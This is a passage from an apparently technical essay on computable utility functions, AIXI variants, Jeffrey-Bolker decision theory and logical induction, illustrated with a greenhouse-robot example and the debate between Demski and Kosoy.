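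Under the liberal transform, an agent that learned more could only narrow down which possibilities remained. The conservative transform loses this property. Ogren gives a counterexample, which in greenhouse terms involves one program, one physical state and a robot that knows nothing about how they are related. Under the conservative transform, the robot confidently concludes that the world doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the program returns "light", it concludes that the world does run it, a possibility it had excluded. It seems wrong for complete ignorance to support a confident conclusion. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar way of escaping monotonicity in 2021 and set it aside for this kind of reason, because they expected it to interfere with learning.

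No one has yet proved that it does. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. The framework has no regret bound, which is a guaranteed limit on how much an agent loses compared with one that knew the truth from the start. Ogren considers such bounds essential for proving that an agent is safe. A list of conditions that only one transform can satisfy would also help, since the main argument for the conservative transform is now that it has convenient properties.

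Kosoy has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism", to bring it closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that it can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computation. She has also sketched a definition of learning in which such an agent first runs computational experiments in a simulator, then installs a program to control its body. The agent learns about mathematics this way because trial and error in the physical world can lead to irreversible mistakes. The definition ignores side effects of the experiments, although running one could itself be a loss for an agent that cares which computations exist.

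Kosoy also thinks the monotonicity principle was partly right, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. The revised theory lets a robot prefer a world without the simulated animal, but the robot may not be able to tell reliably whether it lives in such a world.

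## Checking that the agent can compute the preference

A preference is usable only if the agent can somehow evaluate it. This is easy when the input is a single camera image. A program can sometimes evaluate a preference over infinite histories too, even though it can't read an infinite history to the end.

Suppose the greenhouse robot values green images and gives weight 1/2 to the first day, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. A history is worth the total weight of its green days. After seven days, all the remaining days can add at most 1/128, so a program that reads seven images can print the utility to within 0.01 and halt. The program can reach any greater accuracy by reading more images.

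In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) defines a utility function as computable if there is a program that takes a history and a tolerance ε, prints a rational number within ε of the history's utility, and halts. Demski argues against this requirement because it excludes more preferences than one might expect.

### Computable utility functions are continuous

A utility function is continuous if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Every computable utility function on infinite histories has this property, and the proof is short:

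1. Give the program a history h and a tolerance ε. It prints some number p and halts.
2. It halted after finitely many steps, so it read only finitely many symbols of h. Suppose they all lie among the first n.
3. Take any other history h′ that begins with the same n symbols. The program reads the same symbols, takes the same steps and prints the same p.
4. Both U(h) and U(h′) are within ε of p, so they differ by at most 2ε.

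So for any ε > 0, some finite beginning of h fixes the utility to within ε. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines continuity for functions on infinite sequences this way. Computable functions of real numbers are continuous too. According to Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, Émile Borel noticed this in 1912, long before Turing made the idea of an algorithm precise.

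A continuous function can still be impossible to compute. Suppose we number all programs and let the robot count a green image on day t only if program t eventually halts. The function is continuous because later days still matter less. But a history that is green every day is worth the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all the programs that halt. As Brattka recounts, Ernst Specker used a sum of this kind as an example of a number that no program can compute.

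If the camera can produce only finitely many different images, a computable utility function must also be bounded. Suppose we run the program with a tolerance of 1 and no single number of days is enough for it to halt on every history. Then there are arbitrarily long beginnings after which it still has to read more. These beginnings form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, and such a tree must contain an infinite path (Kőnig's lemma). The program would never halt on the history along that path, which contradicts our assumption that it halts on every history. So some number of days is enough for all histories. There are only finitely many beginnings of that length, so the program prints only finitely many answers, and no history can be worth more than the largest answer plus 1.

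### The button function

In Demski's example of an excluded preference, the agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of 0s, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button, if it does.

Suppose some program computes this function. Given the history 000…, in which the agent never presses, and a tolerance of 1, the program must print a number between −11 and −9 and halt, having read at most the first n symbols, for some n. Given a history that starts with n 0s followed by a 1, and the same tolerance, it reads the same 0s and prints the same number. But this history is worth 10, so the answer is wrong by at least 19. Therefore no program computes the function.

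A program can still approximate this function. It can print −10 as a provisional answer, keep reading, and change the answer to 10 if it finds a 1. Its answer will eventually be right, but on 000… it can never rule out a later 1. A function is lower semicomputable, or computable from below, if a program can approach its value with estimates that never fall. A function worth 10 if the plant never dies and −10 if it ever does can be approached from above, with an estimate that starts at 10 and can only drop. A function is computable exactly when programs can approach it both from below and from above.

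The agent can't solve this problem by studying its own code, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever press the button, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. A designer could instead change the preference by adding a deadline of 1,000 days, so that the program evaluating it only has to read 1,000 symbols. Or the designer could make pressing on day t worth −10 + 20 × 0.99ᵗ, so that a very late press is worth almost the same as never pressing. Both versions are computable, but unlike the original preference, they penalize delay.

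Demski thinks the original preference may be legitimate, and that an agent can form an expectation about it by assigning a probability to ever pressing the button. Kosoy, in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, doubts that anybody needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones first. A robot that will wear out in ten years loses almost nothing by having a deadline, so the example is a weak practical objection. It is a stronger objection to theories such as AIXI, in which the agent may live forever.

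### Undefined expected values

An agent can have a computable preference and still be unable to use it to choose between actions. Suppose the greenhouse has a counter for harvested seeds that can show any whole number, and the robot's utility is the number it shows on day 30. A program can compute this utility exactly by reading thirty numbers. To compare actions, however, the robot has to average over every number the counter might show, and if it has AIXI's beliefs, that average is infinite.

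This happens because a short program can print an enormous number. A program that makes the counter show a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below, might take 200 bits. AIXI gives it a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, but the number is still enormous after being multiplied by this weight. Slightly longer programs can print much larger numbers.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code. It also assumes that utility depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions and is unbounded in a way that a program can verify, as every unbounded computable function is.

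De Blanc numbers all programs and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program that prints a number m, de Blanc constructs an environment that runs the program and then shows the agent perceptions with utility at least m, whatever the agent does. A program can compute a lower bound on the probability of these environments, so B(n) exceeds the inverse of that bound for infinitely many n. In each of these cases the utility times the probability is at least 1, and infinitely many terms of this size can't add up to a finite total.

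If the utility function is unbounded only upwards, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. For the robot with the seed counter, tending the plant, pasting the photo and idling all have infinite expected utility, so they tie. If the utility function is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows for a simpler kind of agent that a computable utility function has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded. The robot could, for example, value n seeds at n/(n + 1). But 99 seeds would then be worth 0.99 and a million seeds 0.999999, so the robot would have little reason to prefer the million. De Blanc also mentions considering fewer environments, or using certain uncomputable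 utility functions that are unbounded but have finite expectations.

The theorem directly covers only preferences about perceptions, though de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some others. He considers this restriction perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care only about how they perceive their families. The problem the theorem identifies doesn't arise for a robot whose sensors have finitely many readings if its utility function over those readings is computable, because the function is then bounded.

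### When no policy is best

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with a different fault. An agent receives a single reward, 1 − 1/t, on the first day t that it acts. The reward is 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The rewards never exceed 1 and every policy has a definite expected value, but for every policy there is a better one.

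If the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists. To see why, imagine a world without chance. At each step, the agent can choose an action that does not lower the upper limit on the utility it can still achieve. Continuity ensures that the resulting infinite history is worth that limit. The utility function in the example with 1 − 1/t is not continuous, so waiting keeps the limit at 1 forever, but the history in which the agent always waits is worth 0.

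The three problem cases fail in different places:

| Utility function | Can a program compute it? | Is the expected value finite? | Is there a best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for ever pressing the button, −10 for never | No | Yes | Yes, press on any day |
| The seed counter's reading on day 30 | Yes | No, given AIXI's beliefs | Expected utility can't rank policies |
| 1 − 1/t for first acting on day t | No | Yes | No |

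An agent can settle for a nearly optimal policy. For example, acting on day 100 comes within 0.01 of anything it could achieve by waiting longer.

The agent may have to settle in this way even when a best option exists. Daniel Lacombe and Specker showed in the 1950s, as Brattka describes, that some computable functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 reach their maximum only at points no program can compute. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the obstacle is ties. Suppose tending and idling are both worth exactly 0.9. Either action would do, but the robot can't confirm the tie, because however many matching digits it computes, the next one might differ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, name this as one reason why AIXI's exact choices are hard to compute. A robot that accepts a small loss doesn't need to confirm ties, because it can stop calculating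 once its estimates are accurate enough. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the best achievable value is computable, so is some policy that always comes within ε of it.

### AIXI with other utility functions

AIXI normally maximizes reward. Wyeth and Hutter let it maximize any continuous utility function over histories, so that a designer could in principle choose its goal. To do this, they first had to deal with an oddity in its beliefs.

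AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print observations, and some of them print a few and then halt or run forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude such programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify them all. Its probabilities for the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, after some history the probability of a green image might be 0.5 and that of a brown image 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 missing. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

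The usual interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies and the history ends. The utility function must then cover finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret the gap as ignorance, because some programs have failed to predict anything. The 0.2 could then be split between green and brown in any way, so the semimeasure represents a set of ordinary distributions.

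An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning it into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function U and a semimeasure ν is

value = ∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

Suppose a green image is worth 1 and a brown one 0.4. The utility is certain to be at least 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Only a green image is worth more than that, so the range from 0.4 to 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Giving all the missing probability to brown produces the same value, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In general, for bounded utilities, the Choquet integral of such a semimeasure equals the lowest expected utility in the set. This resembles the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesian agents.

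A third option, which Ray Solomonoff proposed, is to rescale the probabilities that remain until they add up to 1:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|
| The history ends, and ending now is worth 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62 |
| Worst case, all of it goes to brown | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 |
| Rescale to 0.625 green and 0.375 brown | 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.775 |

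The choice of treatment can reverse a decision. In what Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment, an agent repeatedly chooses action 1, which earns a reward of 1, or action 2, which earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always plays safe gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always takes the risk reaches the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is

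2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

If the gap means death, the agent should play safe. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value than 2/3, because no reward in this environment is 0. The worst continuation after a gap is a reward of 1 at every later step. The history breaks off just before the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the rewards from there on are worth 2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ + … = 2 × 2⁻ᵗ. Weighted by that probability and summed over all t, they add another 2/3. The risky policy is now worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. A worst-case rule makes the agent less cautious here because it uses the worst continuation the agent regards as possible, and the agent doesn't count death as a possible continuation.

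If 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, the two interpretations agree, because the worst future that can follow a gap is a string of zeros, which is worth the same as receiving no rewards. With negative rewards they differ again. An agent that expects −1 at every step and counts death as 0 has a reason to seek death. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied this problem in 2016. Under the Choquet integral, a gap is as bad as the worst possible future, so the agent has no reason to seek one.

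The main technical advantage of the Choquet integral is that it can make the value of the agent's policy computable from below. Wyeth and Hutter show that this holds when the utility function is non-negative and both it and the environment's probabilities are computable from below. A program can estimate the probability that a history begins with green, green, brown by running the hypotheses for longer and longer. As more of them print those images, the estimate rises, and it never has to fall. But the program can't do the same for the probability that a history ends after green, green, brown. A hypothesis that has printed nothing new for a billion steps may still print a fourth image, and the estimate would then have to fall. So if we interpret gaps as death and give utility 1 to histories that end after exactly three days, the value may not be computable from below, even though the utility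 function is simple.

If we add 10 to the button function to make it non-negative, it is computable from below, which means an agent can approximate its value from below although no program computes the function. Some functions that are computable from below, such as the one that assigns 1 − 1/t, still have no best policy.

A lower bound on each action's value also doesn't settle which action is better. Suppose that after an hour of calculation the robot knows that tending is worth at least 0.6 and idling at least 0.5. Both bounds may still rise, and idling's may end up higher. The robot's answer will eventually be right to within any fixed tolerance, but the robot can't tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter call such an answer limit computable, and consider this the minimum requirement for a theory of a perfect agent to guide practical research. With an infinite horizon, AIXI as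 originally defined doesn't meet it, partly because of ties and partly because its formula for value assumes that the agent survives forever. They fixed this by accepting nearly optimal choices and counting rewards that arrive before a history ends.

It is less clear that an agent ought to assume the worst. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism under ignorance, although he thinks the gap represents something imprecise. He also finds the death interpretation forced, because many points where a program stops predicting have nothing to do with danger, and AIXI could expect its own hardware to be destroyed while still expecting observations, perhaps of blackness. A commenter replies that an agent can't improve outcomes it knows nothing about, so they will probably be worse than those it controls.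 That supports some pessimism, but not assuming the worst possible outcome.

### Computing a utility function from choices

In all these cases somebody has written the utility function down, but an economist who observes an agent may know only which lotteries it prefers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but doesn't give a way to compute it.

*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) proves a version that does. The outcomes must form a computable Polish space. This means that a list of simple outcomes comes as close as we like to any outcome, a program can compute the distance between any two simple outcomes, and the space has no gaps. The real numbers qualify, and so do infinite histories of green and brown images, where the simple outcomes could be the histories that are brown from some day onwards.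 A simple lottery gives fractional probabilities to finitely many simple outcomes. The theorem keeps the classical conditions on the ranking of lotteries (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity under mixing) and adds one about computation. Small enough changes to a lottery must never undo a strict preference, and for every simple lottery a program must be able to list regions that together contain exactly the strictly better lotteries, and do the same for the strictly worse ones.

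If a ranking meets all these conditions, it agrees with the expected value of some computable, continuous utility function. The proof also shows how to compute the function from the ranking.

Suppose we set the utility of a dead plant at 0 and a healthy one at 1, and want the utility of a wilting plant that ranks between them. The program can compare the wilting plant with a 1/3 chance and a 2/3 chance of a healthy plant at the same time. The wilting plant must be better than the 1/3 chance or worse than the 2/3 chance, so at least one of these facts will eventually appear in one of the lists. Either fact removes a third of the range, and the program can repeat the process until the range is as narrow as we like. A single comparison with a 1/2 chance could fail, because if the two were exactly equally good, neither list would ever include the answer and the program would wait forever.

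The added condition excludes the button function. Never pressing the button is worse than an even lottery between pressing it today and never pressing it. A history in which the agent presses after a million days is better than that lottery, and so are histories with even later presses, which come arbitrarily close to never pressing. The seed counter fails for a similar reason. A 1 in n chance of n² seeds yields n seeds on average, but as n grows, this gamble approaches a certainty of no seeds.

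Lopez-Wild also proved a partial converse. If the space of outcomes is compact in a computable sense, as the space of green and brown histories is, then ranking lotteries by the expected value of any computable utility function satisfies all the conditions. It is an open question whether the converse holds without compactness.

The theorem shows when we can model an agent as maximizing a computable utility function. It doesn't prove that a rational agent must have one, because the added condition already requires computability, which rationality itself doesn't seem to require. It also covers only lotteries with known probabilities. Lopez-Wild leaves theorems like Savage's, which derive probabilities as well as utilities from choices, to future work.

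### Computable and affordable

None of these definitions limits how long a program may run. Lopez-Wild defends this as a compromise, because computability is a realistic restriction on people, animals and machines, and is much better understood than how much time and memory a calculation needs. He adds that a working economist would need an efficient algorithm.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose the robot discounts the future by 1% a day. To know a history's utility to within 1% of the maximum, it has to look 459 days ahead, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. If it chooses one of three actions each day, there are about 10²¹⁹ action sequences of that length.

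Escardó (2007), in *Seemingly impossible functional programs*, timed a program that decides whether two computable functions agree on every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The program always finishes because each function depends on a limited number of digits. The simplest version took 1.61 seconds to distinguish a function that reads digit 10 from one that reads digit 15. With digit 20 in place of 15, it took about a minute, so each further digit roughly doubled the time. A faster version handled digits 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰ almost instantly by examining only the digits that the functions use, but it slowed down again when they used several.

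Planning has similar limits. Leike and Hutter report that when an agent sees the complete state of its environment, the time it needs to plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If part of the state is hidden, like a plant behind a photo, deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, and such problems are widely believed to have no fast general solution. If the horizon is also unlimited, planning is undecidable.

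Limits of this kind also affect which preferences an agent can act on consistently. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Modibo Camara found that if an agent's choices are computationally tractable and satisfy the expected utility axioms, they look like choice bracketing, which means making each decision as though it were unrelated to the others. Suppose the robot must water each of thirty plants heavily or lightly. There are about a billion combinations, but the robot needs only thirty comparisons if the plants don't affect each other. If they share a tank, thirty separate decisions could drain it. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that look irrational. The robot might save more plants by watering the driest ones first and stopping when the tank is half empty, even if no utility function fits all its choices.

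## Valuing propositions and evaluating only what a decision changes

The greenhouse robot will never hold a complete description of the world, so it can't apply a utility function to one. But it can estimate how good it would be if the plant lived, or if the camera showed green. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that an agent needs only expectations like these, and we don't have to derive them from a function on worlds.

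### Reductive utility

Demski's target is a view he calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which world is actual.
- An agent's preferences are a utility function from worlds to real numbers.
- This function is computable.

On this view, the world is made of some basic stuff, such as quarks, and a set of independent statements about that stuff determines everything else. A utility function that values plants or beauty has to recognize them from these statements, so one that rewards living plants must include a plant detector that works on particles. The view also implies that no doubt about value can remain once the physical facts are known, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones.

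The usual argument for the third part is that an agent must be able to evaluate its utility function because it has to use the function in calculations. This sounds most convincing if we picture the function as a black box that the agent queries with one world after another.

Demski objects that this picture starts from what Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere", which no agent has. From an agent's own standpoint, tables and quarks have the same status, because it infers both from experience. The third part also excludes preferences such as the one about eventually pressing a button. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

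He admits he may be attacking a straw man, and later said the essay set up a "false dichotomy". Someone can reject one part of reductive utility and keep the others, for instance by keeping a utility function over worlds but allowing it to be uncomputable.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms. In their theory, the objects of preference are propositions, such as "the plant is alive" or "the robot tends the plant":

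U: propositions → real numbers

The agent also gives each proposition a probability. An action is just a proposition that the agent can make true.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the motive with Leonard Savage's example of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning, and so on. Every description of an outcome leaves something open, so the outcome's value depends partly on the agent's beliefs.

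One rule connects the values. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true.

Suppose the robot hasn't decided what to do, and gives probability 0.5 to tending the plant, 0.25 to pasting the photo and 0.25 to idling. A living plant is worth 1 and a dead one 0. We can find the value of "the camera shows green" by dividing it into two cases:

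| Proposition | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, with the photo | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Green, without the photo | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73 | 0.55 |

The robot's overall chance of a living plant is 0.55, so a green image is good news. But if the robot learns that it has pasted the photo, the value of green falls to 0.2. The calculation doesn't include soil, pipes or particles. To account for soil later, the robot can divide each row again, and the same rule connects the new values to the old ones.

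*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, explains why the rule divides by P(A) + P(B). Suppose you are almost certain that a picnic will be in an inconvenient park. Without the division, the value of having it in either of two convenient parks would be close to zero just because both are unlikely. But learning that it will be in one of them would be very good news, and the rule should reflect that.

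Bolker proved that preferences over propositions fit this rule if they are complete, transitive and continuous and also satisfy two conditions called averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when these are incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a weak version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition. Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted is there "because we need it", concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better and incompatible with both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally likely, because otherwise C would count for more when paired with the less likely one. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever C we use.

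The theorem also assumes that any proposition the agent considers possible can be divided into two more specific ones, for example by adding how some coin will land. This means no proposition is specific enough to describe a complete world. We can still define a world as an infinite, consistent list of propositions that settles every question, but the agent doesn't need values for such lists.

Jeffrey's theory requires less of an agent than its rivals do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires an agent to rank every lottery, including lotteries that couldn't exist. Broome points out that the agent might have to imagine that tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. In Jeffrey's theory, each proposition has the probability that the agent actually assigns it.

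When an agent's values attach to propositions, its preferences reveal less about its beliefs. Suppose one robot gives the plant a 0.5 chance of living, and values life at 1 and death at −1. Another gives it a 0.75 chance, and values life at 2/3 and death at −2. We can choose the second robot's other beliefs so that whenever the first robot values a proposition at U, the second values it at U/(1 + U/2), which rises whenever U does. The two robots then rank every proposition the same way, although they disagree about the plant's chances. Economists who want to infer beliefs from preferences consider this a serious defect. It matters less to a designer, who can specify the robot's probabilities directly.

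### Evidence and impossible actions

Jeffrey's rule evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken it. This can differ from what the action causes. Recall the two robots that share a water tank, where a robot's own plant does better with heavy watering whatever the other robot does. Suppose each robot thinks that the other will probably do the same as it does, with probability q. Then

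U(light) = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

U(heavy) = 0.2q + 0.95(1 − q)

Light watering has the higher value when q exceeds about 0.59, even if neither robot can influence the other. Causal decision theorists consider this a mistake, because the rule treats evidence of a good result as a reason to act. Broome accepts this objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but thinks the theory is a sound account of value. Learning that you will water lightly is good news, even if that isn't a reason to water lightly. An agent can therefore value propositions in Jeffrey's way and still choose between actions by some other rule.

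The theory also doesn't define a value for a proposition with probability zero, so a robot that is certain it will tend the plant can't use the theory to evaluate idling.

### Expected values for the button

In Demski's button example, pressing the button eventually is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. Suppose the robot gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to pressing it on day n, so 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on.

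After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and "never" still has 1/2. The chance of an eventual press is therefore

2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

If this chance is p, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of an eventual press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
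| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The robot can calculate every number in this table in a few steps, although no program can compute the utility of a history. On the first day, pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth −3.3, so the robot presses.

This works because "the robot eventually presses the button" is a proposition with its own probability. In standard probability theory, that probability must equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days. Demski would drop this requirement, because an agent that can examine only finitely many of its beliefs can't enforce it. But without the requirement, the robot could be certain that it will eventually press the button while giving each day a probability of zero.

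### Logical induction

Jeffrey's theory describes beliefs and values that already fit together perfectly. A real agent has to work out how its propositions are related, and it never finishes. Even ten yes-or-no facts can be combined into 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions, so an agent can't store a value for each one and check that all the values fit together.

Demski therefore prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade shares in statements. A share pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the probability. Prices may be inconsistent at first, but traders remove the inconsistencies by profiting from them. The method requires that no reasonably fast trader can exploit the market without limit.

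The same market can trade shares in utility. In the greenhouse, suppose a share that pays the utility only if the camera shows green costs 0.55, and one that pays it only if the camera shows brown costs 0. Together they pay the same as an ordinary utility share. If the ordinary share costs 0.50, a trader can buy it, sell the other two and keep 0.05 whatever happens. Trades like this push the prices towards agreement with Jeffrey's averaging rule.

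Utility is then a quantity the agent is uncertain about, and the agent doesn't need a function that computes it. In the discussion under the essay, Demski suggests that the shares could pay out gradually as rewards arrive. They might also never pay out, like collectors' items that have a price only because people trade them. Traders could also bet on what will happen if the agent takes a certain action, though normally only bets on the action it takes would be settled.

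This doesn't guarantee the robot will ever press the button. In the simple case it does, because any doubt about pressing later is a reason to press now. But suppose waiting has some benefit, so that pressing on day n is worth 10 − 5/n. On day 10, pressing is worth 9.5. If the robot is 99% sure it will press at some much later time, when the prize will be close to 10, waiting is worth about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it waits. On day 100, pressing is worth 9.95, and the robot waits if it is more than 99.75% sure it will press much later.

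If its confidence keeps rising fast enough, the robot will wait forever. It can learn that it was wrong to expect a press on any particular day, but no finite number of days without a press can refute "I will press eventually". Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about such statements, even in the long run. The robot's belief is false but consistent, and Demski compares it to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and which the usual axioms of arithmetic can't rule out.

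Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem, since people watching such a system might well want it to stop waiting. He suggests that the system learn from their objections, and that we aim to limit its mistakes because we can't expect it to be perfect. He leaves the question of how to give such feedback to later work.

### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy agrees that an agent shouldn't need to know fundamental physics before it can have preferences, but she thinks the argument for Jeffrey's theory is weak. Her most concrete objection is that the expected values can also be uncomputable. The probabilities in the table were easy to add up because they followed a simple pattern.

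In another of her examples, someone chooses a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The robot can compute the probability of a press on any particular day n by running every string of n bits for n steps, because the program can read at most n bits in that time. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

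If the constant is Ω, the expected utility is 20Ω − 10. The robot can approximate Ω only from below, by adding up the probabilities of the programs that have halted so far. Suppose it can accept a sure utility of 2 instead of leaving the button to the program. It should refuse if Ω is above 0.6, and in that case it will eventually find out. If Ω is below 0.6, it may go on calculating forever.

An agent can sometimes decide even when an expected value is uncomputable. If the robot could press the button itself, it would get 10 by doing so, and leaving it to the program would be no better for any value of Ω. A logical inductor would also estimate Ω, and Demski would accept an estimate. But the example shows that an agent that can't compute the utility of worlds may also be unable to compute the values of propositions, depending on its beliefs.

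Kosoy's second objection is that the theory is incomplete because it takes a set of propositions for granted. A full solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to construct them and how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. For the greenhouse robot, the theory explains how the value of "the plant is alive" relates to other values, but not how the robot comes to have such a proposition or what makes it true. Demski hopes that logical induction can supply the missing parts, but Kosoy remains unconvinced. She adds that solving the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions, since infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them.

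Finally, Kosoy questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Demski allows them because he wants to include every preference that nobody can exploit, so that he doesn't accidentally exclude some human ones. He expects this to help in proving results about learning, but says he hasn't tested that intuition. He also thinks that people may go on reconciling their values forever. Someone might see the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie, and never settle on a final function that combines the two outlooks. Kosoy answers that people are only partly coherent, and that we should model their preferences as changing over time. In her view, a machine would have to learn how they change, but a theory of ideal agents doesn't need to explain it. The button and the two outlooks illustrate what Demski's theory could represent, but they don't establish that any actual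 person has an uncomputable preference.

### A smaller set of outcomes

Some readers replied that the difficulty in the button example comes from using infinite histories. If the agent cares only about whether it ever presses the button, the utility function needs just two possible inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed". It returns 10 for one and −10 for the other, and any computer can evaluate it.

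*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar idea precise. It calls a proposition a "concern" if it settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Someone who wants only to be free of pain and to be admired has four concerns, one for each combination. The values of these four don't depend on the person's beliefs, and Jeffrey's rule gives the value of every other proposition.

Demski answers that two inputs can't represent what the agent sees. On any day, the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button so far. It must somehow get from these observations to a belief about whether it will ever press the button, and adding the observations to the domain brings back the infinite histories. A commenter replied that the utility function's domain can be much smaller than the set of things the agent has beliefs about. Demski thinks anyone who says this has already given up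 reductive utility, in which beliefs and utility concern the same worlds, and is reasoning much as Jeffrey did.

He also changes the example so that each day brings a small reward, with the rewards discounted so that they never matter more than whether the agent presses the button, and two inputs are then no longer enough. The commenter pointed out that a real agent couldn't remember every day anyway and would have to keep a summary. Demski agreed, but thinks such limits are a reason to prefer compact propositions to fully specified worlds.

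We could also describe histories differently, by putting a 1 in front of every history in which the agent ever presses the button and a 0 in front of the one in which it never does. A program can then read the utility from the first symbol. But a 1 followed by endless 0s now describes no possible history, and a program can't detect this by reading finitely many symbols. Demski challenged readers to find a description that makes the utility function computable, covers every history and includes no impossible ones.

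The smaller domain makes the utility function computable, but it moves the difficulty into the robot's beliefs, since the robot still has to estimate the chance that the button is eventually pressed. It has the same task under Jeffrey's theory. Demski later conceded that he had shown only that one particular view has a plausible alternative. Any probability distribution and utility function over worlds can be converted into values for propositions. Demski has heard that the reverse is also possible, but only by a method that doesn't yield an algorithm. If so, some agents may have computable values for propositions without having a computable utility function over worlds. The robot with the button is one such agent, given the probabilities in the table above.

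### Lazy evaluation

Neither version requires the agent to work out how good the whole world is. John Wentworth adds that an agent often doesn't need a total value even for the options it is comparing.

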